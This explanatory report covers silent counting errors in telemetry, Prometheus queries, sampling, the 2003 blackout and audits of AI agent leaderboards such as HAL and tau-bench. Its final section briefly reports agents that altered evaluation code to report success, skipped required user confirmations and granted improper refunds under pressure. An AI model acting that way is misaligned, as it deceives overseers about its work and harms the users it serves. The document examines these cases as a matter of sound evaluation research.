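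Suppose a company sends 10 million tokens a day to a model that costs $3 per million, or $30 a day. It then moves 6 million of those tokens to a new model that costs $5 per million but isn't in the price table. The dashboard now shows $12 a day, the cost of the 4 million tokens still sent to the old model. The true cost is $42, because the new model adds $30. The dashboard therefore shows a 60% saving when spending has risen by 40%. A line reading "6 million tokens without a price" would prevent the mistake, much like the warning that Grynets and colleagues' testbed shows when its usage records are incomplete. The price table also has to distinguish a missing price from a price of zero, because a model that the company runs on its own machines may have no charge per token.

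Claude Code's "input" token count excludes tokens read from or written to the cache, where providers store parts of a prompt for reuse. It reports those tokens separately. For a request with 1,000 new tokens, 20,000 read from the cache and 4,000 written to it, Claude Code records 1,000 tokens as "input", although the model received 25,000. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI systems include all three kinds in the input total, so anyone comparing Claude Code with a tool that follows them must first add the cached tokens to Claude Code's count. Anthropic calls its cost metrics approximations and refers customers to the provider's billing data for official figures. Some earlier versions of Claude Code also overcounted tokens by counting certain streamed replies more than once.

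### How much code does AI write?

Companies often report the share of their code that AI writes, and that share depends on what they count and when. *AI in software engineering at Google* (2024) measures code as it enters the editor, dividing the number of characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the total of accepted and hand-typed characters. Anthropic's analytics for Claude Code customers count the lines that match what Claude Code wrote in pull requests that developers have merged into the shared code base.

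The following example measures everything in lines so that the definitions can be compared. In one week, a team types 300 lines by hand and accepts 200 from suggestions. A coding agent adds another 1,200 lines, but 700 of these are removed before the merge. The team merges the remaining 500 and all the typed and accepted lines, for a total of 1,000.

| What counts as AI-written | Divided by | Share |
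|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions (200) | Suggestions and typed lines (500) | 40% |
| Merged lines from the agent (500) | All merged lines (1,000) | 50% |
| Merged lines from the agent and suggestions (700) | All merged lines (1,000) | 70% |
| All lines the agent added (1,200) | All merged lines (1,000) | 120% |

The first row follows Google's formula, which doesn't specify how to treat an agent's lines, since nobody typed them or accepted them as suggestions. The second is close to Anthropic's approach. A team might get the last row by using the line counter in Claude Code's telemetry, which rises whenever the agent adds code, whether or not anyone merges it. A share above 100% is clearly a mistake, but if the agent had added only 800 lines, the same calculation would have given a believable 80%.

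The denominator matters just as much. If the team also copies in a 1,000-line library from another project, the 70% in the third row falls to 35%, while the 40% in the first row doesn't change. A reported rise from 40% to 70% could come entirely from switching definitions.

### Block-lists and the "other" category

A block-list keeps everything it doesn't name, so a new or renamed event stays in the count. When it fails, it usually lets through something the team wanted to remove. For example, if a customer chooses to log prompts, Claude Code puts their text in a field called `prompt` and, since version 2.1.287, also in one called `prompt_text`. A customer whose Collector deleted only `prompt` would have begun storing private text after the upgrade. Anthropic tells customers who remove prompts this way to name both fields.

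Neither kind of list is safer for every purpose, but a team can record every event, whatever its name, and use an allow-list to decide which fields to store. The new tool for sending email would then appear in the count on its first day, while the text of the emails would stay out of the database.

Sometimes a team has to limit the number of names as well, because each one adds a series to the database. It can then count everything the allow-list rejects under a single extra name. In the example with the renamed tool, this takes two more lines:

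```
    else:
        count["other"] = count["other"] + 1
```

As "Task" falls from 1,000 to 600, 100 and then 0, "other" now rises to 400, 900 and then 1,000 above its starting count. The changes cancel out, which suggests a rename. The "other" category adds only one series and stores no private names. As with the unscored transcripts, the categories must add up to the total counted before the filter.

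An "Unknown" category is useful only if people can see it. GitHub labels Copilot events "Unknown" when they lack information such as the model, but its dashboards leave these events out. They appear only in the data that customers download or retrieve through GitHub's API. Dashboard totals are therefore smaller than totals from that data, and people who use only the dashboards can't see that some events lack information.

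A large "other" category can also hide a small new event. If it normally holds 5,000 calls a week and varies by several hundred, 30 calls to a new email tool won't stand out. An alert for names that have never appeared before would catch them, if the team keeps some record of the rejected names. Claude Code partly solves this for third-party plugins by hiding their names by default but sending a hash, a code computed from the plugin's name and the marketplace it came from, so that a customer can count how many different plugins its staff use. A hash gives limited privacy when the original is short or predictable, because anyone can compute the hashes of likely names and look for a match. Anthropic gives a similar reason for not sending a hash of a company's settings unless the company asks for it.

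An "other" category also misses anything that an earlier filter removed. If a company has one allow-list in the Collector and another in Prometheus, it needs to count the records rejected at each.

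## How do delivery failures, sampling and counter arithmetic hide rare events?

A record that passes every filter still has to reach the database, and a query still has to turn the stored data into a number. Software loses some records on the way, skips others to save storage, and can miss an event when it subtracts one counter reading from another. These losses barely change a count in the thousands but can turn a count of one or two into zero.

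### Lost on the way

Waiting for a server to confirm each record slows a program down, so some logging tools don't wait. They may use UDP, an internet protocol in which the receiver never confirms that a message arrived. If the network drops the message, neither the sender nor the receiver detects the loss. With a protocol that confirms delivery, the sender can resend a lost record, but only while it still has a copy.

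Programs keep those copies in a buffer, a limited area of memory where records wait. Suppose a program produces 100 records a second and its buffer holds 2,000. If the log server is unreachable for a minute, the program produces 6,000 records and has to discard 4,000. Buffers are also most likely to overflow when programs are producing many records. An AI agent that is stuck in a loop and sends thousands of unauthorised requests can fill the buffer by itself, so the share of records that arrive may be lowest for the worst sessions.

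Size limits have a similar bias. A pipeline that rejects very large records loses the longest transcripts, and one that truncates them loses the ends of those sessions. Prometheus can limit the size of a scrape and has an optional metric for the size of the latest one. According to Prometheus' *Feature flags*, that metric is −1 if the scrape failed because it exceeded the limit and 0 if it failed for any other reason. Both values are error codes, so averaging the metric mixes them with real sizes.

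A program that sends records in batches loses the last batch if it crashes before sending it, and that batch may describe whatever caused the crash. Prometheus misses any job that starts and finishes between two scrapes. Prometheus' *Instrumentation* advises such jobs to push their results to the Pushgateway, a small server that keeps the last values it received and presents them at every scrape. But the Pushgateway doesn't add values together, so if 50 jobs each push a count of 1 under the same name and labels, each push replaces the last and the total stays at 1.

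### Microsoft's missing security logs

In September 2024, Microsoft lost part of the security logs that its cloud customers use to look for intruders because of a delivery fault. Business Insider, which first reported the loss, quoted Microsoft's notice to customers. In it, Microsoft said that a bug in an internal "monitoring agent" (a program that collects and sends logs, not an AI agent) had disrupted uploads to its logging platform between 2 and 19 September. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* adds, from Microsoft's preliminary review, that the problem began at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September. Microsoft had triggered the bug by rolling out a fix for another bug in its log collection service.

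Microsoft detected the fault on 5 September and began periodically restarting the agents or their servers as a temporary fix, according to Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services*. A Microsoft vice president later told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had solved the problem by reversing a change to the service. CISO2CISO, citing the review, reported that the gaps lasted until as late as 3 October for some services.

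The affected products included Entra, which handles sign-ins, and Sentinel, which collects security events and raises alerts. Microsoft said in its notice that the fault "only affected the collection of log events", so people could still sign in while some records of their sign-ins went missing. According to Petri, Microsoft didn't notify customers until October. A customer who searched the September logs before then and found no suspicious sign-ins had no reason to doubt the result. Business Insider reported no evidence of cyberattacks stemming from the incident, but this is weak reassurance because the missing logs are part of the evidence an investigator would need.

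If a hypothetical 10% of a customer's sign-in records disappeared, the drop could look like a quiet week, and an intruder who signed in once would have a 10% chance of leaving no sign-in record.

### Sampling

A team may also discard records at random because it has too many to store or review. Keeping 1% of sessions, for example, works well for counting common events. If 100,000 sessions in a month include a tool call, about 1,000 of them end up in the sample, and multiplying the sampled count by 100 usually gives an estimate within about 6% of the true number.

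Suppose 20 sessions contain a violation. Each has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 20 are left out is 0.99^20, or about 82%. There is a 17% chance that exactly one is sampled, in which case the team would estimate 100 violations. The estimates average 20 over many months, but in any one month the dashboard shows either 0 or at least 100. There would have to be 299 violating sessions for the team to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

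| Share of sessions kept | Chance that none of the 20 appears |
|---|---|
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 25% | 0.3% |

These figures assume that the software picks each session independently and that the 20 violations are in different sessions. If one session contains all 20, a 1% sample has a 99% chance of missing them. Some systems instead sample by user, applying a fixed formula to each user's ID so that they keep all of a person's sessions or none. If the formula leaves someone out this month, it will also leave them out next month, so collecting data for longer won't reveal their violations.

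The alternative is to keep every record of a rare type and sample the rest. When a session begins, nobody knows whether it will contain a violation, so the software must buffer the whole session and decide what to keep after it ends.

The rule also depends on software recognising the event. Suppose a monitor flags 12 of the 20 violating sessions, and the team keeps every flagged session and 1% of the others. The dashboard now reliably shows 12 violations, whereas a 1% sample of all sessions had an 82% chance of including none. But there is a 92% chance that none of the other 8 sessions enters the sample (0.99^8). The random 1% is still worth keeping because it gives reviewers some chance of finding a kind of violation that the monitor doesn't recognise.

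Mixing the two methods can distort percentages. If the month had 10,000 sessions, the database would hold the 12 flagged ones and about 100 others. Flagged sessions would then make up 11% of the stored records, although the monitor flagged only 0.12% of all sessions. If the software stores the sampling rate with each record, a query can correct for this by counting each flagged session once and each of the others 100 times.

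### A counter that first appears at 1

Counters record every event with little overhead and no sampling, but a query can still miss the first one. Suppose Prometheus scrapes a counter once a minute. People usually count the events in a period with `increase()`, which calculates how far the value rose between the first and last readings. Readings of 0, 0 and 1 give an increase of 1.

Many counters don't exist until the event they count first occurs. Volz (2023) explains in *Dealing with Missing Time Series in Prometheus* that a counter with a label, such as the type of operation, gets a series for each type only when that type first occurs. The first reading is therefore already 1. If nothing else happens, the later readings are also 1, so the calculated increase is 0 even though one event occurred.

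Hai (2017) asked on the Prometheus mailing list whether this was expected, in a post titled *Looks like increase()/rate() do not account for series start*. Brian Brazil, a Prometheus developer, replied that it was, because there had been no increase, "merely a time series appearing out of thin air". *Existential issues with metrics*, a guide from the Prometheus consultancy Robust Perception, points out that a counter first seen at 1 may have counted its event just now, or years ago if Prometheus has only now managed to read it. If Prometheus treated every new series as a rise from zero, connecting it to a program that had handled 40,000 requests over the past year would produce a sudden burst of 40,000.

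The amount lost equals the first reading, however many events follow. Jourdan (2023), in *First value of increase(Counter[Time]) doesn't count*, wanted to chart how often an application used each of several objects, but the first use never appeared. In *Stacked Bar Chart with Increase(Counter[time])*, a forum post about the same chart, three uses of one object and two of another appeared as two and one. An object with 1,000 uses would have shown 999, and the error would probably have gone unnoticed. Similar errors also occur outside Prometheus' own database. Dror (2024), in *one off in a counter*, traced one to Monarch, the system behind Google's managed version of Prometheus, because Monarch ignores the first value it receives.

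When events are spread across many short-lived programs, the count can miss all of them. Suppose a company runs every agent session as a separate process, and 50 sessions in one day each have one blocked command. Prometheus keeps a separate series for each process. The table shows the readings for a process that starts at 12:00:10 and ends at 12:03:30. The readings depend on when the command is blocked and when the program creates the counter.

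| Reading | Event at 12:00:30 | Event at 12:01:30, counter created by the event | Event at 12:01:30, counter created at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:01 | 1 | no series | 0 |
| 12:02 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12:03 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Increase | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If all 50 sessions resemble either of the first two cases, the dashboard adds up 50 increases of 0 and shows 0 blocked commands, even though the database contains 50 series that each have a value of 1. A query that sums the highest value of each series would return 50. This works only if every process started that day and none restarted, since a process that started last week would also contribute last week's events.

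Restarts cause further losses. *Prometheus increase function not considering first value after server reset* (2020), another mailing-list thread, describes a web application whose first login after each redeployment was missing from the count. Prometheus can usually recognise a restart because the counter falls. But Sens, Płotka and colleagues (2023) note in *Prometheus Support for Counter "created" Timestamp* that Prometheus misses the restart if the counter passes its old value before the next reading. If a counter stands at 3, restarts and then counts five events before the next reading, Prometheus reports two events, the difference between 3 and 5.

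### Creating the counter at zero

The standard remedy is to create each counter at 0 when the program starts. Most Prometheus client libraries do this automatically for counters without labels. For counters with labels, the Prometheus guidance is to set a default value for every series the team knows may exist. This doesn't help if the event happens before Prometheus has read the 0, as the first column of the table shows.

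Initializing counters to 0 also requires a list of possible labels. Hai couldn't provide one, because the counter had a label for each web path and the application generated the paths as it ran. Martinez (2022), in *A solution for counters automatic initialization to 0*, announced a Goto.com library that first presents each new counter as 0, so that its rise becomes visible. The process still has to survive until a later reading. Robust Perception suggests a query for counters that are above zero now and didn't exist a minute ago, when Prometheus could already reach the program. The query would catch a new type of violation in a long-running program, but not an event before the first reading of a new process.

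A more general solution is for the program to report when each counter began. In the design by Sens and colleagues, Prometheus inserts an artificial 0 at that time. For the session in the first column, the values become 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the increase is 1. Prometheus ignores start times that are too old, so it still misses the early events of a program it discovers after five hours. If the start time is only milliseconds before the first reading, the calculated rate can be far too high because the interval is so short.

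In September 2026 this solution was still experimental and off by default, and it works only if the monitored program supplies start times. Prometheus 3.14, released in August, lets `increase()` use stored start times, but this is also off by default. Keeping the start times permanently requires a new file format, which is a poor choice for a safety team that needs its records later, because the documentation warns that stored data may be lost when the version changes.

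One of Prometheus's experimental options would make the problem worse for short sessions. If a program gives no start time, Prometheus can estimate one by dropping the first reading and subtracting it from all later ones. It would then store readings of 1, 1 and 1 as 0 and 0, so the event would be missing from the database as well as the chart. Robust Perception recommends an event log instead of a counter where single events matter.

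### Missing series and filled gaps

Prometheus distinguishes a measured zero from a missing series. A query for a counter's increase returns 0 if the counter exists and hasn't risen, but returns an empty result if the series doesn't exist. The dashboard program Grafana displays that empty result as "No data".

Volz warns that Prometheus treats an empty result in an alerting rule as a sign that everything is fine. Suppose a team wants an alert if its monitor scores fewer than 1,000 transcripts an hour. If the monitor stops and its series disappears, the rule has no number to compare with 1,000, so no alert fires. Robust Perception describes a similar problem with a failure ratio, which divides failures by the total of failures and successes. After 50 failures and no successes, the ratio should be 100%. But if the series for successes doesn't exist yet, the result is empty, and an alert for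 a high failure rate doesn't fire.

Missing data can also go unnoticed when it affects only part of a system. Grafana's alerting guide distinguishes "No Data", when a query returns nothing, from a missing series, when one of several series disappears. If one of ten monitors stops, a query that adds up their flags still returns a total, but that total covers only nine monitors.

Alerts for missing data often have a harmless cause. Lightrun's *Un-incremented counters don't have value 0* reproduces a software issue in which a user kept receiving these alerts because a counter of unhandled errors had never increased. The user didn't want to turn them off, because an unreachable server would trigger the same alert.

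Many teams solve this by filling the gap with a zero. Volz gives a query of this form:

```
sum by(job, instance) (rate(violations_total{job="monitor"}[5m]))
or
up{job="monitor"} * 0
```

The first line calculates the rate of violations. If that rate is missing, the last line supplies a zero using `up`, a series that Prometheus creates for every program it tries to read. `up` is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. Multiplying either value by 0 gives 0, so the query also shows zero violations for a monitor that has crashed. Writing `(up{job="monitor"} == 1) * 0` restricts the zero to programs that Prometheus could read.

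| Situation | No filling | `or up * 0` | `or (up == 1) * 0` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter exists and hasn't risen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No violation yet, so no counter | No data | 0 | 0 |
| Someone renamed the counter | No data | 0 | 0 |
| Monitor has crashed | No data | 0 | No data |

Even the stricter version shows zero for a renamed counter. The same risk arises with an experimental `fill(0)` option in Prometheus, which substitutes zeros within a calculation, and with some charting programs, which can draw every gap at zero.

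Filling in zero for a missing counter is justified when the team knows the program was running and would have created the counter if an event had occurred. In the failure ratio, this gives 50 / (50 + 0) = 100%, and the alert fires. To catch the other cases, a team can add a separate alert with `absent()`, which returns 1 when no matching series exists. As Robust Perception's *Alerting on numbers being too big or small is easy with Prometheus* explains, each job needs its own rule, because Prometheus has no way to determine which series should exist.

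### Stale values and the 2003 blackout

A dashboard can also keep showing a number after the job that produces it has stopped. Suppose an hourly job counts the flagged transcripts awaiting review and saves the result for a dashboard. If the job stops when the count is 0, the dashboard may go on showing 0 while the queue grows. *Instrumentation* recommends recording the time when such a job last succeeded. A query can then subtract that time from the current time to get the time since the last success, which keeps growing even if the job is stuck.

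The Register (2004) reported that stale readings and silent alarms contributed to the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off power to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. According to the official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, control room operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, relied on software that raised an alarm when equipment failed or a measurement crossed a safe limit. The last valid alarm came in at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new data filled its buffers until they overflowed. Most of the rest of the system kept collecting correct measurements.

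At 14:41 the server that hosted the alarm program failed. A backup server took over, along with the stalled program, and failed 13 minutes later. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, but their pens stayed at the last valid measurement, and the task force found no indication that anyone noticed. By 15:08 the IT staff had restarted the main server. Its startup checks confirmed that every expected process was running, but the alarm program was still frozen, and the staff didn't ask the operators whether alarms were working again. They learned of the alarm failure when an operator told them at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm.

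The operators took the lack of alarms as evidence that the grid was in order. At 14:32 a neighbouring company, AEP, called about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy had received no alarm about it, and its operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. Between 15:05 and 15:42, three high-voltage lines failed after touching trees. The uncontrolled cascade began at about 16:06.

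The regional coordinator, MISO, could have warned FirstEnergy, but its own analysis tools were effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04. An analyst had turned off the tools' automatic schedule to fix a problem and forgot to turn it back on before going to lunch. MISO staff noticed this at about 14:40, but outdated information about another line still kept the tools from working.

The alarm failure alone doesn't explain the blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the organisation responsible for the grid's reliability standards, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a root cause and blames decisions by people and organisations, including the failure to keep trees away from the lines. Another such decision left FirstEnergy's alarm system with no warning of its own failure, although the task force notes that companies can set one up. Had the operators known that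 the alarms were out, they could have checked the measurements by hand, but this would have been slow because a screen that normally refreshed within three seconds could take as long as 59 while both servers were down.

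## What have audits of AI evaluation pipelines found?

Researchers measure what an AI agent can do by running it on a benchmark, a set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether the agent solved each one. The agent's language model works inside a scaffold, code that gives it instructions and tools and returns the tools' output. A harness runs the agent on every task and records what happens. A grader, which can be a program or another AI model, marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and a leaderboard lists the scores. These systems can miss events or record ones that never happened, just as a company's logging pipeline can.

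Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, gives several reasons why agent evaluations are especially prone to silent errors. In a multiple-choice test, the grader compares each answer with a key, but an agent's grader often runs only when the attempt, called an episode, ends, and the agent's behaviour affects how it ends. Logging software can also record the same model call at several levels, graders can write into the agent's own record, and benchmark developers keep changing the grading code while old scores stay on the leaderboard. Liu found an error of each kind in two public leaderboards, HAL and τ²-bench.

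Researchers at Princeton University run HAL. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the paper that introduced it, describes 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. HAL's shared harness was meant partly to eliminate "common implementation bugs".

### An agent graded half the time

TAU-bench Airline, one of HAL's benchmarks, tests agents on customer service. The agent talks to a customer, played by a language model, and looks up or changes flight reservations in a database. HAL ran nine models in each of two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, which was written for this benchmark, and Generalist, which HAL built for many kinds of task. On the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution uses the database, Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower than Tool-Calling. A reader could conclude that general-purpose agents are much less accurate.

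TAU-bench runs its grader only if the episode formally ends, either because the agent calls a tool that closes the conversation, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human, or because the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. The Generalist agent finishes its work, sends a closing message and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't answer that message with the stop marker, so the grader never runs and the harness stores the episode with a score of zero. TAU-bench graded 98% of the Tool-Calling agent's episodes and only 51% of the Generalist agent's.

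Liu graded the remaining episodes by replaying the agent's actions in a copy of the airline database and applying TAU-bench's own rule. Generalist's accuracy on the 41 tasks, across all its runs, rose from 0.30 to 0.43. Tool-Calling's accuracy barely changed, so the two, which had been 13 points apart, were now tied.

Leaving out the ungraded episodes would not have fixed the score. If the 51% also applies to these 41 tasks, about 59% of the graded episodes passed (0.30 / 0.51), compared with about 27% of the ungraded ones (0.13 / 0.49). The score would then have been 0.59, which is further from 0.43 than the published 0.30.

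Most of the gain comes from tasks that only require the agent to look something up. TAU-bench passes these whenever the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that did nothing could also pass, much as Grynets and colleagues' formula rewarded empty translations. On tasks that require a change to the database, Generalist's accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. This smaller gain is better evidence that successes went uncounted, because the agent had made the required change in all 23 ungraded episodes that passed.

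The results for individual models also vary:

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all episodes graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-3.7-sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| gpt-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| gemini-2.0-flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

After regrading, Generalist still trails Tool-Calling for seven of the nine models, down from eight. Each score rests on one or two runs of about 41 tasks, so a gap of a few points could be due to chance. The scaffolds also have different step limits, and Generalist must open a file to read the airline's policy, while Tool-Calling receives it in its instructions. The regrading removes the evidence for a large Generalist penalty on this benchmark, but it doesn't prove that the two scaffolds are equally good.

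### Doubled costs and the grader's own actions

HAL also publishes what each run cost. Its logging library records model calls as spans. When a scaffold calls a model through a wrapper (a layer of code around the provider's software), the library records one span for the wrapper and another inside it for the provider, both with the same token counts. HAL's code added up every span, so it counted the tokens from these calls twice. Whether this doubled a run's reported cost depended on the scaffold and the provider. Of the 134 runs with logs, HAL reported exactly twice the true token use for 70 and the correct amount for 46.

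One run with Claude Opus 4.1 appeared at $149.98 when it had cost $74.99. Both prices are plausible for 50 airline tasks, so the figure alone didn't reveal the error. HAL doubled only some costs, which made comparisons between agents unreliable, since a $60 run could appear to cost more than a $100 run. HAL's team removed the duplicates before analysing transcripts for its paper, but the code for the cost column still counted them.

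Another error affected the transcripts. TAU-bench's simulated airline system adds every action it carries out to a list. To work out what the database should look like, the grader resets the database and performs the correct actions in the same system, which adds them to the same list. HAL then stored the whole list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of these records, the agent hadn't called any tools, but the complete correct solution was listed as its actions.

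Anyone who used these records to count how often agents cancel reservations would also count cancellations by the grader. Cutting off the end of each record wouldn't remove them all, because when Generalist transfers a customer to a human, the grader runs before the harness adds the agent's closing message, so the grader's actions end up in the middle of the record.

### New grading code for old transcripts

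τ²-bench, a successor to TAU-bench, has a command that regrades stored transcripts with newer code, which is meant to keep old and new scores comparable. Liu tested it with four versions of the software.

The worst error involved telecom support tasks. In some of these, the agent works in "solo" mode, without a simulated customer, and operates the customer's tools itself. The command identifies solo transcripts by checking for one agent name. Four files came from a closely related solo agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt the test environment without the customer's tools. Every replayed call to those tools returned a "not found" message. The command printed a warning for each one but still produced a score. The four scores fell by 0.59 to 0.82, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17. A similar file with the recognised name kept its original score, which suggests that the name check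 caused the drops.

Legitimate corrections changed rankings too. τ²-bench's developers announced a fix to how banking tasks were graded and published scores from before and after it. The fix moved gemini-3-flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In another release, they changed the pass criteria for 14 of 50 airline tasks and listed the changes, but didn't warn that old and new scores were no longer comparable. When Liu regraded 800 older airline episodes, 77 verdicts changed, in both directions, and two models swapped places.

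### How Liu found the errors, and what happened next

Liu audited HAL without running any agents or calling any models. HAL publishes encrypted transcripts and a script to decrypt them, so Liu could compare each published number with the underlying records. To check costs, Liu added up the tokens across all spans, then across only the outermost ones. HAL's figure matched the sum across all spans in 133 of 134 runs, which showed that the mistake was including the inner spans.

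For the transcripts, Liu extracted the agent's tool calls from the model's logged output and matched them in order against the stored list of actions. The unmatched actions had come from the grader, and they also showed which episodes it had reached. As a check, Liu reran the grader on all 1,951 graded records and reproduced the stored score every time.

The version of the audit that Liu released in September 2026 wrongly classed 73 Generalist episodes as ungraded because it looked for the grader's actions only at the end of each record. Liu corrected this in November.

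Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September. On 7 October, a HAL maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three and added notes to the leaderboard. In the notes, the team warns that some costs are too high, that Generalist's airline scores are lower bounds and that the transcripts contain the grader's actions. The published numbers and the archive haven't changed, and people who have already downloaded the data may not see the notes. As of 3 November, the maintainers of TAU-bench and τ²-bench had not replied, so no maintainer had confirmed the telecom error, although an outside contributor had proposed a fix.

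Liu suggests several checks that take little effort. A leaderboard could show the share of episodes that reached the grader, as in "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%". It could also show the ratio of tokens in all spans to tokens in the outermost spans, where a ratio of exactly 2 would suggest double counting. Liu also suggests labeling each recorded action as the agent's, the simulated customer's or the grader's, and reporting the version of the grading code with each score. Each regrading should produce a table of changed verdicts and stop if too many replayed calls fail. Known errors should be listed in a file inside the archive, where people who download it will find them.

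### Error messages graded as answers

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using 48,662 questions and ten models. They examined every stage, from the dataset and the prompt to how the final score was calculated. Where they could, they changed one setting and measured the effect. For example, they applied two rules for reading answers to the same stored outputs, so any difference had to come from the rules. They identified 15 types of failure, and each benchmark had at least two.

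One of the largest errors came from grading failed requests as if they were answers. The SecEval benchmark limits each answer to five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The evaluation code stored the error messages as answers and searched them for the letters A to D, a few of which happened to match the key. These chance matches gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%, compared with 81.4% when the limit was raised to 16 tokens.

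In RedSage-Bench, the code stopped each answer at the first line break. The model Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so the code cut it off before it had answered, and it scored 0%. Without the stop, it scored 85.9%. Another benchmark, CyberMetric, specified the reply format "ANSWER: X", where X stood for a letter. Gemma-4 mostly copied the X literally, and Foundation-Sec returned nothing for 490 of 500 questions.

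In a CTI-Bench task, unreadable answers raised the score because the released code leaves them out. The code could read only 2 of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, both correct, so it reported 100%. Counting the other 998 as wrong gives 0.2%. Neither figure is a good estimate of what the model can do. When Berriche and colleagues reran the task with standard settings and a more flexible way of reading answers, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%. As with the unscored transcripts, the best report from the original run would have been 2 correct, 0 wrong and 998 unreadable.

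These are the most extreme examples, and several affected only one of the ten models. Changing the rule for extracting answers moved one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change among the eight affected models was 1.3 points. Other faults had large effects on most models. An AthenaBench task also ignored unreadable answers, and giving those answers the worst possible score lowered the results of the nine affected models by a median of 55.9 points.

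Berriche and colleagues then ran all eight benchmarks with standardised settings, and nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. The new rankings may not be the true ones, because they depend on how the team chose to treat unreadable answers and partial credit. They also depend on a language model judge, although a second judge agreed with 99.6% of its verdicts. The new harness leaves an answer out of the score if the request to the judge fails.

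The audit also looked for mistakes in the answer keys. It flagged 1,140 questions where at least half of the models with readable answers agreed on an answer other than the official one. An automated search of authoritative sources checked 998 of these and found 238 wrong keys, which is 23.8% of the checked questions and about 0.5% of all 48,662. The true number could be higher, since this method can't find a wrong key that most models agree with.

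### Tests that reject correct programs

A benchmark can also record every result accurately but use a bad rule for grading. SWE-bench Pro has models add features to real software projects and grades their code by running tests on it. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for an older benchmark. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

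An automatic filter examined the 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, which identified 249 as broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any broken tasks among them would add to these totals.

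Some tests reject working programs because they require details that the task description never mentions. Some descriptions omit a requirement or mislead the model. These faults lower scores. Weak tests raise scores by accepting incomplete solutions, and the engineers judged weak tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

Models can pass some broken tasks. OpenAI reports that the best models went from passing 23.3% of the public tasks to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests explain part of this. A model might also guess an unstated detail or remember the original code from its training. Adding back the broken tasks or removing them from the total therefore isn't enough to correct the score.

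### The case for reading the logs

Evaluators cannot detect these faults from a pass rate alone. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that they must also study the agent's instructions, actions and outputs. Kapoor and Kirgis also worked on HAL, which had already benefited from such analysis. According to HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page, the team removed a third scaffold's results in December 2025 because its examples contained test questions.

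People who use a score to decide whether to deploy an agent usually assume that the score reflects the agent's ability, that this ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent will work safely. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases where each assumption failed. Some agents changed the evaluation code to report success, which made their scores too high. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, made one model's score 16% too low. Other agents completed a task but broke a rule, for example by skipping a required confirmation from the user.

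In one case study, researchers used TAU-bench Airline with 13 models. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks where better models did relatively worse. Language models then read the transcripts to judge whether the official verdicts were right, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had official solutions that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

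The study's main measure was the chance that an agent solves the same task five times out of five. Removing the faulty tasks, which were half of the total, raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks (2 × 20.8 − 40.0), and removing half of the tasks when agents almost never pass them will always nearly double the average. The result shows how much the faulty tasks lowered the score, but not how agents would do on repaired versions. Kirgis and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe the increase as ability that the benchmark had hidden.

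The logs also contained safety events that the pass rate doesn't count. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass rates, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, for example by granting an improper refund.

Kirgis and colleagues respond to several objections, including that evaluators should simply build better benchmarks. They reply that nobody can predict every shortcut an agent will find, especially in long tasks. HAL's team set out to remove implementation bugs and still missed three, which supports this reply.

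A benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so how the agent gets its results matters. A shortcut may stop working after a small change in the environment, and a dangerous step may do real damage outside a test. Others might say that only results matter, and that an agent that finds an unexpected shortcut has shown its ability. But the case for looking beyond results is convincing for the paper's examples, such as an agent finding the solution in a project's history, because a new project's history won't contain the solution.

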